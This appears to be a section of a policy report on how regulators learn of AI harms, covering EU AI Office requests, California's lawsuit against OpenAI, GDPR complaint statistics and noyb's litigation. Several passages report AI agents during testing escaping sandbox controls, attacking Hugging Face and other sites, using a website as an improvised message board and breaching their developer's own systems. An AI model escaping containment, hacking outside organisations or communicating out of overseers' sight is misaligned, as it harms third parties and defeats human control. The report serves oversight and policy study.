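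Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office. Herbosch argues that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covered this one but may not cover future ones.

OpenAI did not formally report two other incidents to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. The other involved RubyGems, an online software library. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation, and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

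The law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. Under a narrow reading, the regulator must rely on other sources to learn of incidents that a company considers minor, and in the RubyGems case that took about four months.

Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both developers voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office asked for more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

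### California's investigation and lawsuit

California moved faster from investigation to lawsuit. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). His office announced the investigation in September, served an investigative subpoena (a compulsory demand for evidence) on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

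The investigation revealed far more than the attack had. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made only 27 of these incidents public. Outsiders could not have complained about the other two-thirds or so because they did not know about them.

The state does not know how dangerous the incidents were, and the total does not show it. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of answering the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, OpenAI was able, for at least six weeks after receiving a subpoena, to withhold most of what the state needed.

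Bonta sued under two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, without proper oversight, tested models it knew to be dangerous.

The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The court could count many more violations, for example if it treated every misleading statement as a separate one. The state has also asked the court to order the company to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and remove the danger. Those orders could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

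OpenAI had answered some of the criticism before the suit. In a report of 26 August, it acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. It said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also said the incident had not affected customer data or its services. It presumably meant its own customers, because Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets. On 25 September, OpenAI also announced a pause in training its most capable models, and the pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

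The news site CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment on the day of the suit, but its report, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), included no reply. The state's allegations remain unproven.

A coalition of 15 American states also responded, with a letter telling OpenAI to preserve its documents, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop the tests until it could show that they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, seeking documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

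The European Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected it to open proceedings against both companies in December or January.

### Patrol or response to an alarm?

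| Official step in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| EU copyright requests, August | Missing training summaries and unanswered informal questions |
| EU safety requests, August | New powers, a few weeks after widely reported incidents |
| California's investigation, announced in September | The Hugging Face attack |
| FTC demands, October | Safety incidents at the two companies |
| EU questions about the breaches, reported in October | The companies' own disclosures, which the AI Office found insufficient |

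Only the copyright requests look like a true patrol. The August safety requests are harder to classify because they covered general practices at several developers, as a routine check would, but the Commission sent them soon after the incidents and not to every developer. In May, Christoph had contrasted sending routine requests to all the developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice with waiting for a specific failure, and the Commission's approach fell somewhere between the two.

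In the Hugging Face case, officials responded after the victim told OpenAI about the attack and OpenAI's disclosure brought it to regulators' attention. Neither step required a formal complaint or standing. But the attack came to light this way because the agents' target had the technical skill to notice it and the means to make itself heard. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's agents also compromised OpenAI's own internal systems, a breach that no outside victim could have reported.

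Hugging Face could report only what had happened to it, but California's investigators could ask about everything that had gone wrong in testing. A single credible report led to an investigation in which OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents. A routine request for a list of all such incidents might have produced the same number earlier, if OpenAI had noticed them. According to the complaint, OpenAI had missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before the attack, so even an honest answer in June might have been incomplete.

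### Staff and expertise

The AI Office has few staff to look for violations on its own initiative. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small and the Office as significantly under-resourced for its mandate. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has since become responsible for many AI systems as well as models, and handling complaints leaves its staff less time for their own investigations.

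The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, suggests the likely pace. The Act's main duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and it later pursued TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, even though the team was larger and had experience from competition law. Christoph nevertheless argues that the cases changed how platforms behaved, because companies saw that the Commission was willing to act.

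Money alone would not solve the staffing problem, because few people outside the leading developers know how to evaluate their models. The AI Office held a workshop on what would make an outside evaluator qualified and independent, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Independent evaluators are hard to find in such a small field, because an expert may have worked for one of the developers or hope to do so.

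The Office has also sought advice on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models through the European Commission's *Call for participants*. If that leads to evaluators working inside developers, it would bring the EU much closer to patrol-style oversight. The EU's scientific panel is another source of expertise, but it is very new. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

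### Testing before release

The AI Office may also lack the legal power to investigate these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. According to Bot Mutiny, Scannell also thought it a stretch to argue that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

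A Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation, saying that the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not have to treat an escaped agent as a product on the market, but it would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applies to a model before its release. The EU courts may have to decide whether it does.

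Even the Commission official's interpretation rules out most proactive checks of testing. The AI Office could act after a model escapes but could not enforce the rules that might have prevented the escape. It can still request information, and Constantin reports that its requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A developer could object that the question concerns exempt research, and the Office would then have to defend its request before it learned anything.

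### Voluntary access in the United States

American officials can demand documents when they investigate a suspected breach, as California and the FTC did. For routine checks of models before release, they have relied heavily on developers' consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The institute can test what the companies provide, but the agreements do not let it demand access or seek a fine if a company refuses, as the AI Office can.

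Private auditors are in an even weaker position because they cannot issue subpoenas. They see only what the developer agrees to show them, and their contracts may limit what they can publish. They can still investigate incidents and inform legislators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. According to Johnson's CyberScoop report, METR was also among the organisations that told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

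A developer that expects a bad result can refuse a voluntary audit or narrow its scope. Such audits will therefore tend to cover the more careful companies and the tests they are least worried about, which is the opposite of choosing audits by risk score. A law could partly correct this by letting the regulator choose the auditor and the tests, and requiring the auditor to report serious findings directly to the regulator.

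## Complaints by affected users

The GDPR gives users a much stronger right to complain than the AI Act, under which they can expect little more than a reference number. Under Article 77 of the GDPR, people can complain to a data protection authority, the national regulator that enforces the GDPR, if they believe an organisation has handled their personal data unlawfully. Article 57(1)(f) requires the authority to handle every such complaint, investigate it "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant about its progress and outcome within a reasonable period.

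Almost everyone in Europe can use this right, because almost everyone has personal data held by some organisation. It covers AI developers when they train models on personal data or store users' conversations. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, long enough to see the effects of a system in which nearly anyone can complain and the regulator may not ignore them.

### Complaints, investigations and fines

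Data protection authorities together receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Between May 2018 and late 2023, they also opened more than 20,000 investigations on their own initiative, about 3,600 a year, or roughly one for every 27 complaints. Over the same period, they imposed more than 6,680 fines totalling about €4.2 billion.

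Complaints have risen sharply since then. Spain's authority, the AEPD, received 64% more in 2025 than in 2024, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) reported a 45% rise. The table adds figures for France (Digital Watch, *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*, 2026), the German state of Hesse (heise online, *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*), the Netherlands (Linklaters, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Complaints Report 2025*) and Luxembourg (CNPD, *Annual report 2025*, 2026).

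| Authority | Complaints in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 30,931 | +64% |
| France | 20,150 | +10% |
| Ireland (all new cases from individuals) | 16,160 | +45% |
| Hesse | 6,070 | +58% |
| Netherlands (formal complaints only) | 5,077 | +93% |
| Luxembourg | 846 | +40% |

The authorities count differently, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the totals. The Dutch authority, for instance, also received 6,052 tips.

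Almost half of the value of the fines that European data protection authorities imposed in 2025 came from one investigation that a regulator opened on its own initiative. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, lists 2,161 fines worth about €1.15 billion in total. Slovakia imposed the most, 542, but they averaged less than €900 each. Ireland imposed only four, worth €531 million, and nearly all of that came from the own-initiative case, which was against TikTok over transfers of user data to China.

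### How complaints crowd out other work

Between June 2022 and June 2023, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 staff members of data protection authorities in all 27 member states for its report *GDPR in practice* (2024). Most said the duty to process every complaint took staff away from investigations opened on the authority's own initiative. Some said their authority could not investigate risky uses of data on its own initiative at all. One interviewee, who wanted to open more such investigations, said "people can't complain" about much of what happens online "because they don't know at all".

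This can happen quickly. Suppose an authority has 8,000 staff-days a year, a complaint takes two staff-days, and an own-initiative investigation takes 400.

| Complaints per year (invented figures) | Days spent on complaints | Days left over | Own-initiative investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

For every 200 extra complaints, the authority can carry out one fewer investigation. A rise from 3,000 complaints to 4,000 would end its own-initiative work. If complaints rose from 3,000 by 45%, the same percentage as in Ireland, the authority would need 8,700 days just to handle them. To keep its five investigations as well, it would have to expand its staff by about a third.

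Two days per complaint is a plausible assumption. About a quarter of the Irish authority's 295 staff deal directly with complaints, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). If each works 220 days a year, they spent about 1.4 working days on each of the 11,734 cases the authority concluded in 2025.

The interviews are weaker evidence than a staffing record would be, because FRA did not check what the staff said and officials who want a larger budget have a reason to stress their workload. Ireland also finished four large inquiries in 2025, its record year for complaints. But the authority opened the TikTok inquiry in September 2021 and another of the four in July 2021, when it had far fewer complaints. If the recent surge in complaints is crowding out new inquiries, the effect on fines may not appear for several years.

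The European Commission replies that authorities are free to divide their resources among their tasks. In the example, the authority could always reserve 2,000 days for its five investigations. With 4,350 complaints, it would then leave 1,350 unhandled each year, and the people who filed them could go to court over the delay. Staff told FRA that such court challenges were becoming more common.

Authorities can also spend less time on each complaint. Some group similar complaints and investigate them together, and others send standard replies or use hotlines to assess grievances before anyone files them. Authorities had resolved more than 20,000 complaints through amicable settlements by the time of the Commission's report. If such methods cut the average time per complaint from two days to one and a half, the authority in the example could handle 4,000 complaints and still run five investigations.

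Complaints can also help an authority choose its own investigations. In 2025, 32 authorities jointly examined how organisations respond when people ask them to erase their data, and 764 organisations answered the authorities' questions. The EDPB chose this subject partly because authorities often receive complaints about it. A staff member quoted by FRA suggested the opposite approach for data breaches, which organisations must report themselves. An organisation that reports many breaches may simply know the rules, so inspecting "those who we never hear from" could reveal more.

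### How often a case ends in a fine

The privacy organisation noyb, which files many complaints itself, thinks the authorities lack will more than money. Its *Data Protection Day* (2025) uses EDPB statistics to calculate that only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023, counting both complaints and own-initiative investigations, ended in a fine. The Commission's totals suggest a similar rate. If authorities received 100,000 complaints a year for five and a half years and opened 20,000 investigations, 6,680 fines would amount to about 1.2% of cases.

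The national rates range from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands. Bulgaria has the second-highest rate, at 4.19%, while France is at 0.10% and Ireland at 0.26%.

noyb argues that more money has not led to more fines. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% between 2020 and 2024 without a significant increase in the number it imposed. noyb also points out that Spain issued 378 data protection fines in 2022 and 3.7 million speeding tickets. That comparison is weak, because a speeding ticket follows a measured offence, whereas a complaint is an allegation that the authority has yet to test. But some data protection breaches are almost as easy to establish. A company either answered a customer's request for their data or did not, and noyb argues that authorities could process such cases quickly and in a standard way.

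The authorities base their case on their growing workload. Staff numbers rose by more than 25% in 14 member states between 2020 and 2024, according to the Commission, but only five authorities considered their staffing adequate. One official told FRA that complaints to their authority had risen by 80% in two years.

A low fine rate does not show how many complaints deserved a fine. Authorities told FRA that a large majority of complaints were trivial or unfounded, and authorities should not fine companies over unfounded complaints. However, the authorities themselves decide which complaints are unfounded, so their description is not independent evidence.

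National law also affects the fine rate. In Denmark, only courts can impose GDPR fines, and Slovenia lacked the legislation needed to impose them until 2023 (EDPB, 2023). The rate also counts a €900 fine the same as a €530 million one, and it counts a fine that resolves hundreds of similar complaints only once.

An authority can correct a breach without a fine. It can reprimand a company, order it to hand over or erase data, or ban a use of data. The next table covers all 2022 decisions in which authorities used corrective powers, including fines. It combines the EDPB's figures for staff and decisions with the Commission's figures for complaints.

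| Country, 2022 | Complaints | Complaints per staff member | Corrective decisions | Decisions per 1,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 32,300 | 31 | 3,261 | 101 |
| Spain | 15,128 | 69 | 774 | 51 |
| France | 12,193 | 45 | 178 | 15 |
| Italy | 30,880 | 209 | 222 | 7 |
| Netherlands | 13,133 | 76 | 17 | 1 |

Germany's high rate and Italy's low one fit the authorities' explanation of staff shortages, since Italy had almost seven times as many complaints per staff member as Germany. Staff shortages are unlikely to explain the gap between the Netherlands and Spain, though. The Dutch authority had only slightly more complaints per staff member than Spain's, but Spain's took 45 times as many corrective decisions. The table leaves out complaints that an authority resolved informally, perhaps by phoning the company, so the Dutch authority may have helped more people than its 17 decisions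 suggest. Even so, noyb's argument that some authorities choose not to use their powers looks sound for the Netherlands, but less so for Italy.

The figures also don't count breaches that the threat of a fine prevented. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 61.5% said fines against other organisations would influence their own company's compliance. If they are right, a few well-chosen fines could improve compliance more than a high fine rate would.

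### Who complains

A regulator that relies on complaints needs them to come from the places where breaches occur. *Why Complain?* (Weil and Pyles, 2005) compared American workers' complaints with estimates of how often employers broke the law. It estimated roughly 130 violations of overtime rules for every complaint. The industries with the most violations were often not those with the most complaints, so inspectors who followed the complaints would have missed many of the worst employers. Workers who complain risk their jobs and share any benefit with their colleagues.

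Chatbot users have less to fear from a developer than workers have from an employer. If they do not complain, it is more likely because they do not know their rights or whom to contact. In a 2024 survey cited by the Commission, 72% of people in the EU had heard of the GDPR, but only 24% knew which authority was responsible for protecting their data.

Awareness of the GDPR may explain part of the difference in complaint rates between countries. In 2022, the Dutch data protection authority received about 75 complaints per 100,000 residents and the French authority about 18. In the Netherlands, 88% of people had heard of the GDPR, compared with 64% in France. A comparison of two countries cannot prove a link, and differences in how the authorities count complaints may also matter. But Dutch organisations are unlikely to have broken the law four times as often as French ones, so the number of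 complaints is a poor guide to the number of violations.

People also complain most about what is close to them. Most of FRA's interviewees mentioned complaints about neighbours' security cameras, and one said that most cases were disputes between private individuals. Authorities received very few complaints about sensitive data or the misuse of data online, which are more like the problems AI raises.

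Complaints from ordinary people can nevertheless change how companies behave. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in China on firms whose emissions data showed that they had broken pollution limits. The researchers randomly assigned firms to different kinds of citizen appeal or to none. Public appeals to the regulator on social media reduced violations by about 62%, while private appeals had a much smaller effect. Regulators also made more effort when the researchers added "likes" and "shares" to a post.

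Two differences limit what the experiment implies for AI. The volunteers could cite official emissions data in their appeals, so a regulator could easily check their claims, but no comparable public data exists on what AI developers do. GDPR complaints are also normally made privately to an authority, like the less effective appeals in the experiment. Publishing complaints might put more pressure on authorities, but it would also favour people with a large online following, whose complaints are not necessarily the most serious.

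### Complaints written with AI

People used AI to write many of the new complaints in Ireland, according to Des Hogan, chairperson of the Data Protection Commission. Some complainants pasted a chatbot's whole answer into the form, including their own prompt or the chatbot's follow-up questions. Hogan said AI had increased the volume and complexity of the documents. Another commissioner, Dale Sunderland, accepted that AI can help people to complain, but said staff then had to work out what the complaint was about. He advised people to "submit something short and to the point".

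The Irish authority has not kept up with new cases. It concluded 12% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, but received 45% more. It received about 4,400 more cases than it concluded in 2025, compared with about 700 more in 2024. In June 2026, the commissioners expected to receive more than 20,000 cases that year.

Paul McDonagh-Forde, the Irish authority's representative in Brussels, told a conference in May 2026 that authorities across Europe had seen the same trend. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that the authorities attribute it largely to complaints drafted with language models. MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* also describes a considerable increase across Europe in 2025.

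AI is probably not the only cause of the rise in complaints. Spain's data protection authority credited greater awareness of rights and the ease of filing, according to teiss' *Spanish data watchdog imposed €20 million in data breach fines in 2025*. heise online mentions cheap technology and video surveillance as well as AI. French complaints grew by only 10%, although people in France can use the same chatbots.

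Companies' use of AI may also add to complaints, since customers who cannot reach a human at a company may turn to the regulator. In Hamburg, submissions to the data protection authority rose by 60% and complaints about social media platforms nearly tripled, according to MLex's *Hamburg data watchdog received 'exploding number of complaints,' 2025 report says* (2026). The authority warned that many companies were using AI to cut customer service instead of improving it.

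The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024. It linked the rise to AI tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026). Only 133 of the 2025 complaints were admissible, 23% more than the year before, so the admissible share fell from about 19% to 5%.

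This closely resembles the earlier invented example in which complaining took almost no effort. The damage was limited because most of the inadmissible complaints were about bodies the Supervisor does not oversee, which staff can often see at a glance. A national authority has a harder task when a well-written complaint is about a company it does oversee, because it may have to investigate before it can tell whether the complaint is sound.

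Longer complaints can strain an authority even if their number stays the same. In the capacity example, 3,000 complaints left time for five investigations. If each complaint took two and a half days instead of two because staff had to search a long text for the allegation, the authority would have time for only one investigation. A form with short answers to specific questions would prevent much of this extra work. People who write poorly or do not know the law could still use AI to explain what happened to them, which is its main benefit for complainants.

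### Which AI harms users can see

Some AI harms leave a user with plain evidence, some leave only a hint, and others leave nothing.

| What happens | What the user can see | What a complaint can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reveals someone's conversations or states something false about them | The output itself | A screenshot and a date |
| An automated system rejects an application | The rejection, but usually not the reason | One case, and grounds to demand an explanation |
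| A system treats one group worse than another | Only the user's own result | One piece of a pattern |
| A developer trains a model on someone's data | Usually nothing | A suspicion, unless the model repeats the data |
| A developer skips a safety test or loses control of a model during testing | Nothing, unless the model harms someone outside the company | Nothing before the harm |

The Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining its automated decisions. The company's algorithm had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit ratings, and the customers had asked why. They could not see how the algorithm worked, but they knew that it had rejected them, and the law gave them a right to an explanation.

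A Croatian bank used its mobile app to scan customers' phones and send back a list of every app they had installed. The scans affected 433,922 people, and the country's data protection authority fined the bank €1.5 million. Few customers could have noticed the scans. Much of what AI developers do with personal data is similarly hard for users to detect.

Discrimination is hard to detect from individual complaints. Suppose an automated hiring tool rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men. Of every 1,000 qualified women, it rejects 300, of whom 100 would have succeeded if it had treated women like men. None of the 300 can tell whether she is one of the 100, and a complaint from any of them would look like an ordinary dispute about a job. An authority could find the pattern only by testing the tool or comparing large numbers of results.

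Under the GDPR, users can ask an organisation what data it holds about them. Organisations told the Commission that people use this right of access more than any other GDPR right. Users who suspect a problem can find evidence for a complaint in the answer. But civil society groups report that answers often arrive late or incomplete, and the right covers only the user's own data.

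## Complaints by civil society organisations

A civil society organisation can collect hundreds of results from a hiring tool and look for a pattern that no single applicant could see. It can also hire lawyers and wait years for an answer, which few people would do over a small loss. But a regulator has to treat the organisation's letter as a complaint only if the organisation has standing, which under the GDPR it normally gets by representing an affected person.

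### How an organisation gains standing

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets people give a non-profit organisation a mandate, a formal authorisation to act for them. The organisation must have public-interest aims in its statutes and be active in data protection. It can then file a complaint, challenge the authority's decision in court or sue the company. It can also claim compensation for the person if national law permits.

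One willing user is therefore enough to bring a practice that affects millions of people before a regulator, but the user's role has to be more than a formality. In early 2024, Belgium's data protection authority dismissed a complaint by the privacy organisation noyb because the mandate came from a noyb trainee and noyb had chosen the grievance beforehand.

Article 80(2) of the GDPR allows member states to let organisations act without a mandate from the people affected, which helps when those people don't know that anything has happened to them. Many countries have not used this option, and Britain decided against it in 2021. In April 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, where national law allows such cases, Germany's federation of consumer organisations could sue Meta without a mandate and without naming a user whose rights Meta had violated.

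A 2020 EU directive on collective actions opened another route in June 2023. Member states designate "qualified entities", which can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice or to order compensation for a whole group of consumers. To sue in another member state, an entity must have been publicly active for at least a year, be independent of business interests and disclose how it is funded. noyb gained this status in late 2024.

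| Route | Whose permission the organisation needs | Where it can take the case |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 80(1) | An affected person's | A data protection authority or a court |
| GDPR, Article 80(2) | Nobody's, but only if national law allows it | A data protection authority or a court |
| EU collective action | A member state's, through designation | A court |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Nobody's | The AI Office or a national authority |

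The directive on collective actions also covers the AI Act. It could partly make up for the lack of a right to complain about general-purpose models, but only where a breach harms or may harm consumers as a group. A consumer organisation could more plausibly sue over a skipped safety evaluation than over a missing summary of training data, since a novelist who wants that summary is not complaining as a consumer. The organisation would first have to find out that the evaluation had been skipped.

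### From a complaint to a €210 million fine

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed a complaint against Facebook, now part of Meta, on behalf of an Austrian user. Facebook had told its users to accept new terms or leave. noyb said this forced them to consent to the use of their data for personalised advertising. Facebook replied that it did not need consent, because personalised advertising was part of the service it had a contract to provide.

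noyb filed in Austria, but Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission led the case. Under the GDPR, the lead authority drafts a decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the lead authority does not accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
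| 25 May 2018 | noyb files the complaint with the Austrian authority, which passes it to Ireland |
| August 2018 | The Irish authority opens its inquiry |
| October 2021 | It circulates a draft decision with a fine of €28 million to €36 million |
| Autumn 2021 | Ten other authorities object |
| 2022 | The Irish authority refers the dispute to the Board |
| 5 December 2022 | The Board adopts its binding decision |
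| 31 December 2022 | The Irish authority adopts its final decision, with a fine of €210 million |
| 4 January 2023 | It announces the decision, along with a €180 million fine in a parallel case about Instagram |

The Irish authority had accepted Meta's argument about the contract and proposed a fine mainly because Meta had not clearly explained how it used data. The Board rejected that argument, and the final fine was about six times the maximum in the Irish draft.

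That draft came more than three years after the complaint. noyb could not take the dispute to the Board itself, because only the authorities can. If the ten other authorities had not objected, its complaint would have ended with a much smaller fine and a ruling that favoured Meta on the main question.

### How much of the fines noyb can claim

noyb calculates that EU authorities imposed €4.29 billion in GDPR fines between 2018 and 2023, and that €1.69 billion of this resulted from its litigation. That is 39% of the total from one organisation. Almost €1.6 billion of noyb's share comes from two Meta cases, the advertising case (including Instagram) and a €1.2 billion fine in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

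The advertising case clearly began with noyb, but the origin of the larger fine is more complicated. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who chairs noyb, complained about Facebook's data transfers in 2013, four years before he founded the organisation. His complaint led to two landmark rulings by the Court of Justice. However, the Irish authority imposed the fine in an inquiry it had opened on its own initiative in August 2020, after the second ruling. Official statistics therefore list the largest fine credited to noyb under own-initiative investigations.

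Schrems still arguably deserves credit. According to noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023), he had to fight three sets of litigation against the Irish authority to make it act, at an estimated total cost of more than €10 million. Without his complaint, the authority would have had no court rulings to follow up. This argument doesn't extend to the size of the fine, because the Irish authority had proposed no fine at all and the Board made it impose one.

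| What counts as noyb's | Amount | Share of all fines, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything noyb claims | €1.69 billion | 39% |
| The same without the data transfer fine | €0.49 billion | 11% |

The lower figure counts only cases that formally began with a complaint, and the higher one counts every case that noyb or its founder prompted. Even the lower figure is high for one small organisation. Neither figure shows how much Meta would have paid without noyb, since an authority might have pursued some of these practices anyway.

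Complainants can also share a case. France's €50 million fine against Google in January 2019 followed complaints by noyb and by La Quadrature du Net, a French group acting for almost 10,000 people. If both claimed the whole fine, adding their totals together would count it twice. noyb's own figures are not always consistent. In May 2023 it credited itself with nearly €2 billion in fines on Meta that year alone, more than its later total for all companies over six years.

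noyb's record looks much worse by number of cases. Of the more than 800 it had filed by May 2023, authorities had not decided 85.9%, and 58% had been waiting for more than 18 months. About 6% had ended in a settlement or withdrawal. Authorities had made a legal finding in 3.9%, or roughly 31 cases.

However, most of those cases came in three large batches. noyb filed 101 complaints about data transfers in August 2020, 422 about cookie banners a year later and another 226 in August 2022. These 749 complaints make up about nine-tenths of the total, so the rate of undecided cases mainly reflects how authorities handled batches of similar complaints. It is weak evidence of how a single, carefully argued case would fare. But similar complaints should be among the easiest to decide, which supports noyb's charge that the authorities are slow.

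The cookie complaints also show that an organisation can bring many cases with little effort. noyb used software to scan websites and draft the complaints, and gave companies a month to fix the problems before it filed. In the first round, the threat of a complaint led companies to fix 42% of the violations within the month, without any work by a regulator. But the hundreds of complaints that followed added to the workload of authorities already short of staff.

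### False statements by ChatGPT

noyb has used the same methods against AI developers. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could only block answers, and that would have blocked other information about the person too.

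A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his children and was serving 21 years in prison, and it mixed this with true details about his family and home town. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to fix the model.

By then, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer repeated the story, but Holmen could not check whether the false information remained in the model. By the end of 2025, 20 months after the first complaint, neither complaint had led to a published decision.

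### Meta's plan to train on users' posts

noyb got a much faster response when it acted before a practice began. In 2024, Meta told European users, as the GDPR required, that from 26 June it would train its AI models on their public posts. noyb filed complaints in 11 countries on 6 June and asked for an urgent procedure. On 14 June, Meta paused the plan at the Irish authority's request.

The authority had already been in talks with Meta, so the complaints may not fully explain the result. But they came when delay hurt the company. In most GDPR cases, a company continues the disputed practice while the authority deliberates. Meta, however, had announced a date for starting to train, and keeping to it would have meant starting with an urgent case pending in 11 countries.

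The pause lasted 11 months. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May. noyb formally warned Meta that it might bring an EU collective action, and a German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne for an emergency order. The Irish authority let the plan go ahead after Meta made changes, including an easier way for users to object. The organisations had won this change and the delay, but the Cologne court refused the order on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later.

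### A complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

American organisations need no mandate to complain to the FTC, but their complaints have no more legal force than anyone else's. On 30 March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI. It argued that GPT-4, then the company's newest model, was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. It also asked the agency to stop OpenAI from releasing further commercial models until the company had safeguards in place.

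In July 2023, the *Washington Post* reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI and sent it a 20-page demand for information. The questions covered false statements about real people and the leak of users' conversation titles that March. Both subjects overlap with the complaint, but they had also been in the news for months, and the FTC did not say what prompted the investigation.

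The complaint may therefore have helped to start an investigation, but the group did not get what it had asked for, and OpenAI went on releasing models. More than two years later, the FTC had announced neither charges nor the end of the case. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to review investigations begun under the previous administration to check whether they placed too heavy a burden on AI innovation.

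### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so watchdog groups can check a developer's conduct against its framework. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken it. The allegation concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

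OpenAI had rated this model a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level. Its framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and said its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks without help, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before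 the release.

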